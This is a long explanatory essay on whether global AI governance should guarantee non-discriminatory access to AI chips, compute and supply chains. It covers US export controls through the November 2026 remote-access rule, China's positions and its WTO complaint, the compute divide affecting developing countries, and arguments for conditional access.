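# Should global AI governance guarantee non-discriminatory access to AI chips, compute and supply chains?

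## What access means and which rules limit it now

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models in data centres. The computing power they supply, usually called compute, is one of the main inputs to AI development. Since October 2022 the United States has required sellers to get an export licence from the government before shipping the most powerful of these chips to buyers in China. It has since changed the list of affected chips, buyers and countries several times. China objects, and asks that global AI governance leave no country shut out of AI technology or its supply chain. Many developing countries also want fairer access. They mostly host little computing capacity, though for many of them the main obstacle is money. The proposal that most directly answers China's complaint is non-discriminatory access, meaning access that does not depend on the buyer's country. That definition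 does not specify what a country would have access to, or what a guarantee would oblige anyone to do.

### Buying, renting and making

A company can get compute by buying AI chips and installing them in its own data centre, which requires money up front, a building and a great deal of electricity. It can also rent chips from a cloud firm, sending its work over the network and paying for the time used. Using rented chips in another country is called remote access, and it lets a company in Shenzhen train a model on machines in Malaysia without any chip entering China. A government planning further ahead may want the machines, materials and design software to make chips at home. This takes years and tens of billions of dollars, and the factory will still depend on foreign suppliers for spare parts and servicing.

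For a long time, US law treated buying AI chips differently from renting the use of them. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, concluded that its export rules didn't cover supplying computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore remotely use chips that they could not buy. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this gap as the target of the newest US rule. If a guarantee of access covered only purchases, governments could still close the rental market. Even if it covered rentals too, they could still withhold the machines that make chips.

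### What a guarantee could promise

The weakest promise would be that no state bars a buyer because of nationality. A stronger one would give all buyers the same licence conditions, the same waiting time and perhaps the same price. Both promises only limit what governments may do. A promise to supply countries that cannot pay is different, because somebody has to fund it and somebody has to decide how much each country gets.

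Even if every government kept a promise not to discriminate against Malawi, the country would still have no AI chips because of their price. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) lists the destinations for which AI chip exports now need a US licence. They are three groups of countries on existing US control lists, plus five named states, and Malawi is not among them. No country-based licence rule therefore stops a Malawian university with no Chinese parent company and no large Chinese customers from ordering Nvidia's best chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate from trade statistics that servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which they take as a sign that many held AI chips. Ten servers at that price would cost about $4 million, before electricity,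 cooling and staff, in a country where income per head is well under $1,000 a year.

### Why a few governments can restrict supply

Export controls on most products fail quickly because buyers find other suppliers, but AI chips have few other suppliers. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the AI chips sold in the world and relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC's only rivals in the most advanced chips, Samsung and Intel, make far fewer. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, which closes the most direct route to making advanced AI chips there.

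China also controls a chokepoint further up the supply chain. It refines nearly all the world's gallium and most of its rare earths, and it has required licences to export gallium since 2023 and several rare earths since 2025. A guarantee that covered supply chains as well as chips would also bind China.

The United States makes few of these goods domestically, so much of its power depends on the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies US export law to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant that relies on equipment derived from them. TSMC's factories use American machines, and its customers use American design software. An Nvidia chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore subject to US licensing even if it never enters the United States.

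BIS extended this reach to chipmaking equipment in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the change added two foreign direct product rules for certain machines made outside the United States and bound for China, other arms-embargoed countries or particular blacklisted companies. For some of those machines, it also removed the usual allowance for a small share of US content, so any amount of certain US-origin parts brings a machine under US law. The same package covered high-bandwidth memory, with a threshold low enough to catch every type then in production, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). BIS exempted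 Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own equipment controls, from the new equipment rule. The United States needs both governments' cooperation because Japanese and Dutch companies make machines that no American firm can replace.

### US rules from October 2022 to January 2026

BIS's first broad controls, released on 7 October 2022, required licences to sell China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips there. Originally, whether a chip was covered depended on both its processing speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and so stayed just outside the limits.

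A year later BIS closed that route with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the link-speed test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the controls on chipmaking machines. The 2023 changes also made the licence requirement depend on who owns a buyer rather than where it is. Since 17 November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever in the world it takes delivery, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. Nvidia again built a chip to fit under the limit, the H20, which has a TPP of roughly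 2,400 against a threshold of 4,800.

The most ambitious rule came in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips and then sorted countries into three tiers by how easily they could escape it:

- The United States and 18 allies and partners could receive chips freely, under an exception that the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes in Sandler, Travis &amp; Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.
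- Arms-embargoed countries, China among them, stayed shut out.
- Everyone else, more than 120 countries by the count of Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter hostile to the rule, faced national quotas.

Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small orders did not count against the quota, and data-centre operators that met security requirements could obtain separate authorisations. The middle tier included Poland and India. The rule was the clearest case so far of a government rationing compute by nationality, and most of the countries it restricted were not adversaries of the United States.

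The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and US partners. The older controls remained. A year later, some exporters were still unsure whether these controls required licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China, and BIS confirmed in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that they did.

US policy on direct chip sales to China changed direction twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that even the H20 now needed a licence, which amounted to a ban. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.

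BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into regulation on 15 January. Officials used to review these export license applications with a presumption of denial. They now review them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that admit the H200 but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders for US customers and that the recipient screens its own remote users. An independent US laboratory must test each shipment, though it may test only a sample. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the maker's shipments to customers for use in the United States.

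Oddly, the January rule's softer review applied only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, while BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese firm therefore had some chance of obtaining H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but very little for one in Kuala Lumpur. It could still rent computing power from someone else's data centre in Kuala Lumpur without a licence.

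### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of that gap. According to the BIS press release (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through "data centers in third countries". The text uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" in US government usage, but the products are the same.

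The rule requires a seller to get a licence before shipping AI chips to any data centre abroad if the seller knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Arms-embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule does not require a licence for renting out the compute itself. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. Officials review applications case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network or products for an online shop, are exempt.

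"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. It is the same for the H200, which has the same processor with more memory. A Blackwell B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 36,000, which lowers the limit to about 330 chips. The limit is small compared with the largest training clusters, which hold hundreds of thousands of chips, but a university group or a modest start-up could work within it.

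Operators will find it hard to stay under the limit by splitting a contract. As Morrison Foerster explain, the limit applies across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work over a network as one unit. It also applies after the sale, so if a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later switches them to a large Chinese tenant, the switch needs a licence. Centres that already served such tenants before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

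A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the passing on of chips from an approved buyer or country to a barred one. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. But the requirement does not apply to buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports. So an American cloud company can fill a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. The Singaporean firm could object to this under a guarantee of equal terms, but not under a guarantee against nationality bans alone, because the rule does not bar it from buying chips.

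The rule also affects companies that design chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. Factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to rebut this presumption for designers in countries subject to a licence requirement.

Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the quotas and a control on exporting the trained parameters of certain advanced AI models. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for AI chips. BIS has therefore given up rationing chips to most of the world for now, but it still has the legal means to resume.

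BIS had not amended the rule by early December 2026, and it is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Chips that never leave the United States are not exports, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would bring remote access under export law.

Sellers have gone further than the US rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that companies selling Nvidia chips have told cloud firms they will supply nothing if any of the capacity goes to Chinese customers. Nvidia itself previously refused only customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, and the US rule allows any amount up to 12,000,000 TPP without a licence. A Chinese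 start-up that wants fifty chips can therefore rent them legally but may find nobody willing to rent to it. A guarantee that bound only governments would not directly help that start-up unless it also removed the legal risk that makes sellers cautious.

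## The case for guaranteed equal access

China's government argues that AI is a means of development, that every state has an equal right to it, and that a few states should not decide who may build it. It set out this position in October 2023, a year after the first broad US chip controls. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) claims "equal rights to develop and use AI" for every country, whatever its size or political system. It objects to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and to disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the US controls are the obvious target. Its non-discrimination clause concerns bias in data and algorithms, so the demand about chips rests on the passages about equal rights and supply chains.

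Under the initiative, states should not obstruct one another's AI development, but no one is obliged to supply chips. A US official could argue that declining to sell American goods obstructs nobody, but that argument is weaker for goods made elsewhere. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can stop a factory in Taiwan from filling a Chinese order even when both companies want the sale. Chinese officials call this "long-arm jurisdiction", and it is the hardest part of the US system to defend as a country's choice about its own products.

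In 2026 China made the same argument in trade terms. In June, days after BIS confirmed that its controls reach Chinese-owned companies abroad, a commerce ministry spokesperson urged Washington to "stop discriminatory measures against China", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). The foreign ministry called the November rule on data centres "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day and accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Both ministries said that the United States stretches the idea of national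 security too far. In the reported remarks, neither discussed BIS's stated reason, the diversion of chips through third countries.

### What the UN resolution asks for

The UN text that best supports China's case is resolution 78/311, which China sponsored and the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors and US support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Paragraph 6 of the resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life cycle of AI systems. On the day of the vote, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used this language to criticise a proposed US rule on investment in Chinese AI and chips, saying that such actions did not foster an inclusive business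 environment.

His reading has some basis, because the resolution defines the life cycle to include sale and procurement. But the resolution does not mention chips, compute or export licences. It encourages states to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so an owner that does not like the terms can refuse, and it calls for equal opportunities "while respecting intellectual property rights". It also covers only non-military AI. This limit matters because the US government justifies its controls by military use, and the same chip can train a weapons-planning system or a translation tool. Given these limits, and because the resolution is non-binding, the United States could support all of it without changing any licence rule.

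### Later plans and a new organisation

China's later proposals offer poor countries more practical help but cover chip controls in less detail. In September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a capacity-building plan at the United Nations. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher who sat on the UN's advisory body, describes the plan in *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All*, published by ai-ethics-and-governance.institute. He lists ten Chinese actions, including building data and service infrastructure, setting up joint laboratories and supporting open-source communities. Countries would learn to develop their own AI instead of only receiving it.

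The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, goes further on compute. It calls for faster construction of data centres and computing power, a common standard for computing power, and help for the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". It also asks states to reduce and remove technology barriers. But it has no equivalent of the 2023 sentence about disrupting the supply chain. It also asks only for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, so a US official could accept that wording and still classify a Blackwell chip as sensitive.

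Leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, also asked for developing countries to have a larger role in AI governance. In a statement issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, they said the United Nations should be at the centre of that governance.

A year later China founded its own intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it there on 16 July 2026. According to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), it will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary does not mention a right to chips or compute. *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global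 AI cooperation body* (Bu, Chen and Chen, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the members, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The United States did not join, so the organisation cannot oblige it to issue a licence. Brazil and Indonesia both signed, and four months later the new US rule required a licence for AI chips bound for either country.

### The compute divide

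Developing countries have a separate complaint, which would remain even if every export control disappeared. *Governing AI for Humanity*, published by the UN's AI Advisory Body in September 2024, reported that no developing country hosted any of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models. The gap between the few countries with large AI computing capacity and the many with little or none is called the compute divide. China has many large clusters, so the count evidently does not treat it as a developing country, although China's diplomats do. The count is also more than two years old, and companies have since built large AI data centres in Malaysia.

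The advisory body supports part of China's argument about who decides. It looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. But its members did not ask for a guarantee of compute, because they thought it "unrealistic to promise access to compute" that even rich countries and companies struggle to get. To "put a floor under the AI divide", they proposed a global fund and a network of UN-affiliated centres that would offer expertise, compute and training data.

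A guaranteed floor could follow what the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests for the countries with the least AI capacity: a small amount of local compute, topped up with rented cloud services and paid for from taxes, philanthropy or aid. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those that can barely use AI to those that develop leading models. Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable internet, unstable electricity, very few experts and hardly any structured data. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The report suggests these funding sources because private investors mostly stay away from the two lowest tiers, where the likely returns do not cover the risk. Open models, which anyone may download and adapt, would spare these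 countries the cost of training their own.

Speakers at a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026 described similar obstacles. In one session, recorded in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme spoke of a divide in "affordable and available" compute and another in adoption, where AI reaches a country through outside vendors faster than its institutions can handle it.

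El Salvador's vice president, Félix Ulloa, told the session that his government had given out more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets. Google supplies the classroom software, and Elon Musk's xAI provides a free AI tutor for each public-school pupil. Some pupils in mountainous areas with poor coverage could not connect and played solitaire on their laptops.

El Salvador depends on two American companies to keep the services running, though it did not need to import any AI chips for them. Ulloa did not say what would happen if xAI began to charge. At the same session, an official from the UN's disaster risk office warned against depending on technologies that a country cannot inspect, adapt or govern. For a country in this position, owning some compute would be worth the money even if renting were cheaper.

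A lack of money, electricity and skills holds back the poorest countries far more than licences do, and a promise to supply or finance compute would help them more than a ban on discrimination. The ban would help China most, followed by countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where companies have the capital and power supply to build large data centres but now need US permission to fill them with chips.

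The poorest countries might still gain indirectly. Chinese cloud companies sell in many developing countries, and if they cannot get enough chips, their customers have fewer suppliers. A country with no use for a large cluster today may also want protection in ten years against quotas like those of the AI Diffusion Rule. Poor countries therefore have reasons to vote for China's proposal, even though guaranteed access would not by itself give them the money to buy servers.

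### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

Trade law already comes close to guaranteeing non-discriminatory access. The most-favoured-nation rule in Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to give every other member the best terms it gives any country, on exports as well as imports. On 12 December 2022 China opened a WTO dispute, DS615, by requesting consultations with the United States over its chip controls. China has since expanded the case several times to cover newer rules.

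*Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) examines whether China could win a case against US export controls. The facts seem to support China's most-favoured-nation claim. US officials applied a presumption of denial to many applications to export to China, while under later rules they presumed approval for other destinations. China would not have to prove that it lost a particular sale, because a member can challenge rules as they are written.

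No panel has applied GATT Article I to security-based export controls, which weakens the legal argument for equal access. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States licensed exports to Eastern Europe more strictly than exports elsewhere. The GATT members treated the complaint as a security matter and rejected it by 17 votes to 1, without deciding whether the licensing broke Article I.

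Article XI gives China a more direct argument. It forbids restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes, including restrictions "made effective through" export licences. The United States could reply that the drafters meant only licences for dividing up a quota, but earlier rulings help China. A 1988 panel found that Japan had restricted semiconductor exports merely by taking up to three months to issue licences. A 1999 panel in a case against India held that any import licence that officials are free to refuse is a restriction. But the United States could cite a case that China lost in 2012 over its raw-material exports. The panel accepted that a government may use licences to carry out a measure that one of the treaty's exceptions allows, as long as officials do not have unlimited discretion to refuse. The legality of the US licences would then depend on whether an exception covers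 the export controls.

The exception is Article XXI, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include war or another emergency in international relations, and trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. The US holds that each state judges for itself whether the exception applies. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations, the US ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), agreed but wrote that national security issues are "not susceptible to review" by WTO dispute settlement.

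WTO panels have rejected that position since 2019, when one ruled on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. The panel said that a state largely decides what its security interests are and how to protect them, but must do so in good faith. It also said that the panel, rather than the state, decides whether a war or emergency exists. Russia won because it was plainly in an armed conflict with Ukraine.

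In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar. It still ruled against the Saudi refusal to prosecute piracy of a Qatari broadcaster's programmes, because the refusal had no plausible connection with security. In December 2022 the United States lost cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its requirement to label Hong Kong goods as Chinese. The panels found no emergency serious enough to justify either measure. The tariff rulings came three days before China filed its chip complaint.

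Jaffe expects the United States to have trouble proving an emergency over chips too. The panel in the Hong Kong case required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, and the United States and China still trade goods worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The clause on military supply is more promising for the United States. It requires no emergency, and reports that Chinese military bodies have bought Nvidia chips despite the controls suggest that some exports would reach the military. No panel has yet said how strong that link must be, or whether it could justify denying chips to every civilian buyer in China.

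Jaffe concludes that China's claims are a "close call". He thinks the availability of the security defence ranges from likely to a close call, depending on which test a panel adopts.

US policy in 2026 may have made the security defence a little harder to make. The government now approves some H200 sales to China for a share of the proceeds, so a panel could reasonably ask why a danger to essential security becomes acceptable when the government is paid. The United States would answer that it still withholds Blackwell chips and screens H200 buyers. That might be enough, since panels require only that a measure be plausible as protection.

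The question may never reach a panel. China could have asked for one in early 2023, but four years after its first request the case is still at the consultation stage. The WTO's usual pace doesn't fully explain the delay. China requested consultations over US clean-energy subsidies in March 2024 (USTR, *GATT 1994*), and its commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that a panel had ruled in its favour (MOFCOM, 2026).

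Even a win at the WTO would have little immediate effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments, which it did for the 100th time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* pointed this out the week China filed its complaint.

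### China's own export controls

China may also have a reason not to push for a ruling, since a strict reading of Article XI would apply to its own licences for gallium and rare earths. In 2014 it lost a WTO case that the United States, the European Union and Japan had brought against its export quotas on rare earths.

Critics say China demands open supply chains only where it is the buyer. In December 2024, it retaliated against new US chip rules by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a ban that plainly discriminated by nationality. China eased some of its mineral controls in November 2025, but in June 2026 its commerce ministry issued a notice on handling public reports of violations of the controls on strategic minerals (MOFCOM 2026). In October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing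 clusters, AsiaOne reported.

Chinese officials reply that such controls are lawful and limited. When the rare-earth restrictions drew protests in October 2025, the commerce ministry said they were not bans and that it would approve compliant applications for civilian use. On the AI draft, it said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. These are fair points about a licensing system that covers all destinations, but they do not excuse the 2024 ban, which named one country. Preventing misuse is also close to the reason the United States gives for its own controls.

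The inconsistency does not make the argument for equal access wrong, and Senegal or El Salvador could make the same argument consistently. But China might not accept a guarantee that bound everyone, because mineral controls have been useful to it. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. In return for looser Chinese mineral controls, it then agreed to suspend that extension for a year, a concession that China had not obtained in nearly three years of WTO consultations.

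## The case for choosing who gets access

The United States defends its chip controls as a way to keep advanced computing from China's armed forces. The argument depends on four claims, each of which critics dispute: advanced AI gives military, intelligence and cyber advantages; building it takes a lot of compute; a government can withhold chips but not software; and nobody can reliably tell civilian buyers in China from military ones. If all four are true, selling to China on equal terms means supplying its military.

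### The four premises

When BIS issued its first broad controls in October 2022, it cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which pools civilian and military research and industry. A year later, BIS listed the uses it feared, including nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, battle planning, signals intelligence and mass surveillance. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule for BIS to issue. That rule adds "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" to the list.

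One commenter on the 2022 rule objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some do, but answered that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced chips. That reply concerns physics simulation more than AI. The evidence on AI itself is newer and mostly concerns cyberattacks. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that its Claude Mythos Preview model had shown "very real risks to cybersecurity", with possible disruption of finance and critical infrastructure.

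In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was close to the best American ones on some tasks and cheaper to train, and critics challenged the claim that AI depends on compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that the drop in cost roughly fit the normal trend. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold each year, and said that companies spend the savings on stronger models, so a company that wants to lead still needs the most chips.

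This answers the objection only for the most advanced models. At Amodei's rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1.6 million three years later, little enough to train on a few smuggled or rented chips. While they work, controls might keep China behind the leaders, but they can only delay its access to any particular dangerous ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, think the delay is still useful, because the biggest spenders will usually discover a dangerous ability first and can prepare defences before others have it.

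Chips are easier to withhold than software because somebody has to manufacture and ship them, whereas anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it. Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that US companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this illicitly and that Beijing calls the charge "groundless".

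But people smuggle chips too. Amodei argued in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the allegations are true, one company came close to the amount Amodei thought would be hard to hide, although its trade did not stay hidden.

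The fourth claim matters most for a guarantee of equal access, because it is the reason for restricting Chinese hospitals and game studios along with the army. BIS wrote that military-civil fusion had made it "much more challenging" to identify deals that are purely civilian. Yet the US government now does some of this sorting. It reviews H200 sales to China case by case, and its November rule exempts commercial recommender systems because, BIS says, they "do not pose the same national security threat". A customer could use the same chips to rank videos and to train a model, so the exemption makes sense only if data-centre operators can see roughly what their customers run. If they can, the government has less reason to treat other civilian customers as indistinguishable from the army.

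BIS denies that its controls are "protective trade measures", but some supporters of the controls are less careful to separate security from competition. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would keep chips from "our foremost enemy" and also help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

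### Amodei's case for a lead

Amodei is probably the best-known defender of the controls inside the AI industry. In his 2025 essay, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he expected a "bipolar world" in which China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. If it could not, he expected that only the United States and its allies would have such systems at first, and they might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI. In a footnote, he said the goal was to stop authoritarian countries "from gaining military dominance", and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits.

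He has made a separate argument about safety. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he said that if the two countries were neck and neck, nothing would restrain either of them. Early in 2026 he told the news site Axios, in remarks that Finviz republished, that cutting off China's chips would give "the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers". He also opposed the H200 sales, calling them "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" at Davos that January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

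These two arguments are in tension, because a country that uses its lead to build still better AI as fast as possible is not using it to slow down and test. Export controls also don't make American companies cautious, and those companies are racing one another. Amodei seems to accept part of this. In a June 2026 essay, he described export controls and similar measures as ways to keep options open, but added that they "are not enough". He also called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. Under rules like those, a lead over China could provide time for safety work that would otherwise depend on each company choosing to wait.

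Critics also say that controls intensify the race they are supposed to manage. In the 2025 essay, Amodei hopes for a "commanding and long-lasting lead" for the United States and its allies, and a Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that China should spend more and share less about safety. Amodei can answer that the race came first, since in 2017, five years before the controls, China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. But that doesn't show that the controls have had no effect on how hard China competes. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up his case as a choice between living under all-powerful American-owned AI and living under the Chinese-owned kind, but other governments, such as Brazil's or Indonesia's, might not want either.

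Anthropic has money at stake. Chinese companies give away models that compete with Claude and are often more affordable for users in developing countries. Chips that don't go to China are also available to American buyers, including Anthropic. But in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which one of its executives told the Financial Times would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make Amodei's claims false, but it is a reason to check them against other evidence.

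### Why chips are the part that governments can count

A group of AI governance researchers arrived at chips by a different route, asking which ingredient of AI a regulator could get hold of at all. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and find four differences:

- Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity.
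- It is excludable, meaning that an owner or a government can keep somebody from using a chip, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone.
- It is quantifiable, since a regulator can count chips and knows how fast each one is.
- A handful of companies make the chips and the machines behind them, so there are few places to check.

The properties in this list would also let a government steer compute towards universities or poor countries, so they don't favour refusing chips to anyone. The paper discusses this use as well as restriction. It also warns that control over compute could concentrate power and invade privacy, and advises regulators to leave small-scale computing alone.

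Later work has looked at placing conditions on access instead of refusing it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of their largest customers and verify the information those customers provide. Such conditions are easier to enforce when compute is rented than when chips are sold, because a cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, while a chip is hard to recover once it has been shipped abroad. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes how rival states might check each other's large AI projects using protected whistleblowers, security features built into chips and separate monitoring devices, though some of this equipment does not exist yet.

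### Access in return for checks

Conditional access means granting chips or compute in return for commitments on security, safety or political alignment. The AI Diffusion Rule partly worked this way. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg say it aimed to get the best US technology to buyers and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". But China could not have qualified however much inspection it accepted, and the quota for a country such as Poland depended first on its tier.

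Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the 2024 compute paper, proposed a more generous arrangement in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its close allies would form a club. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology.

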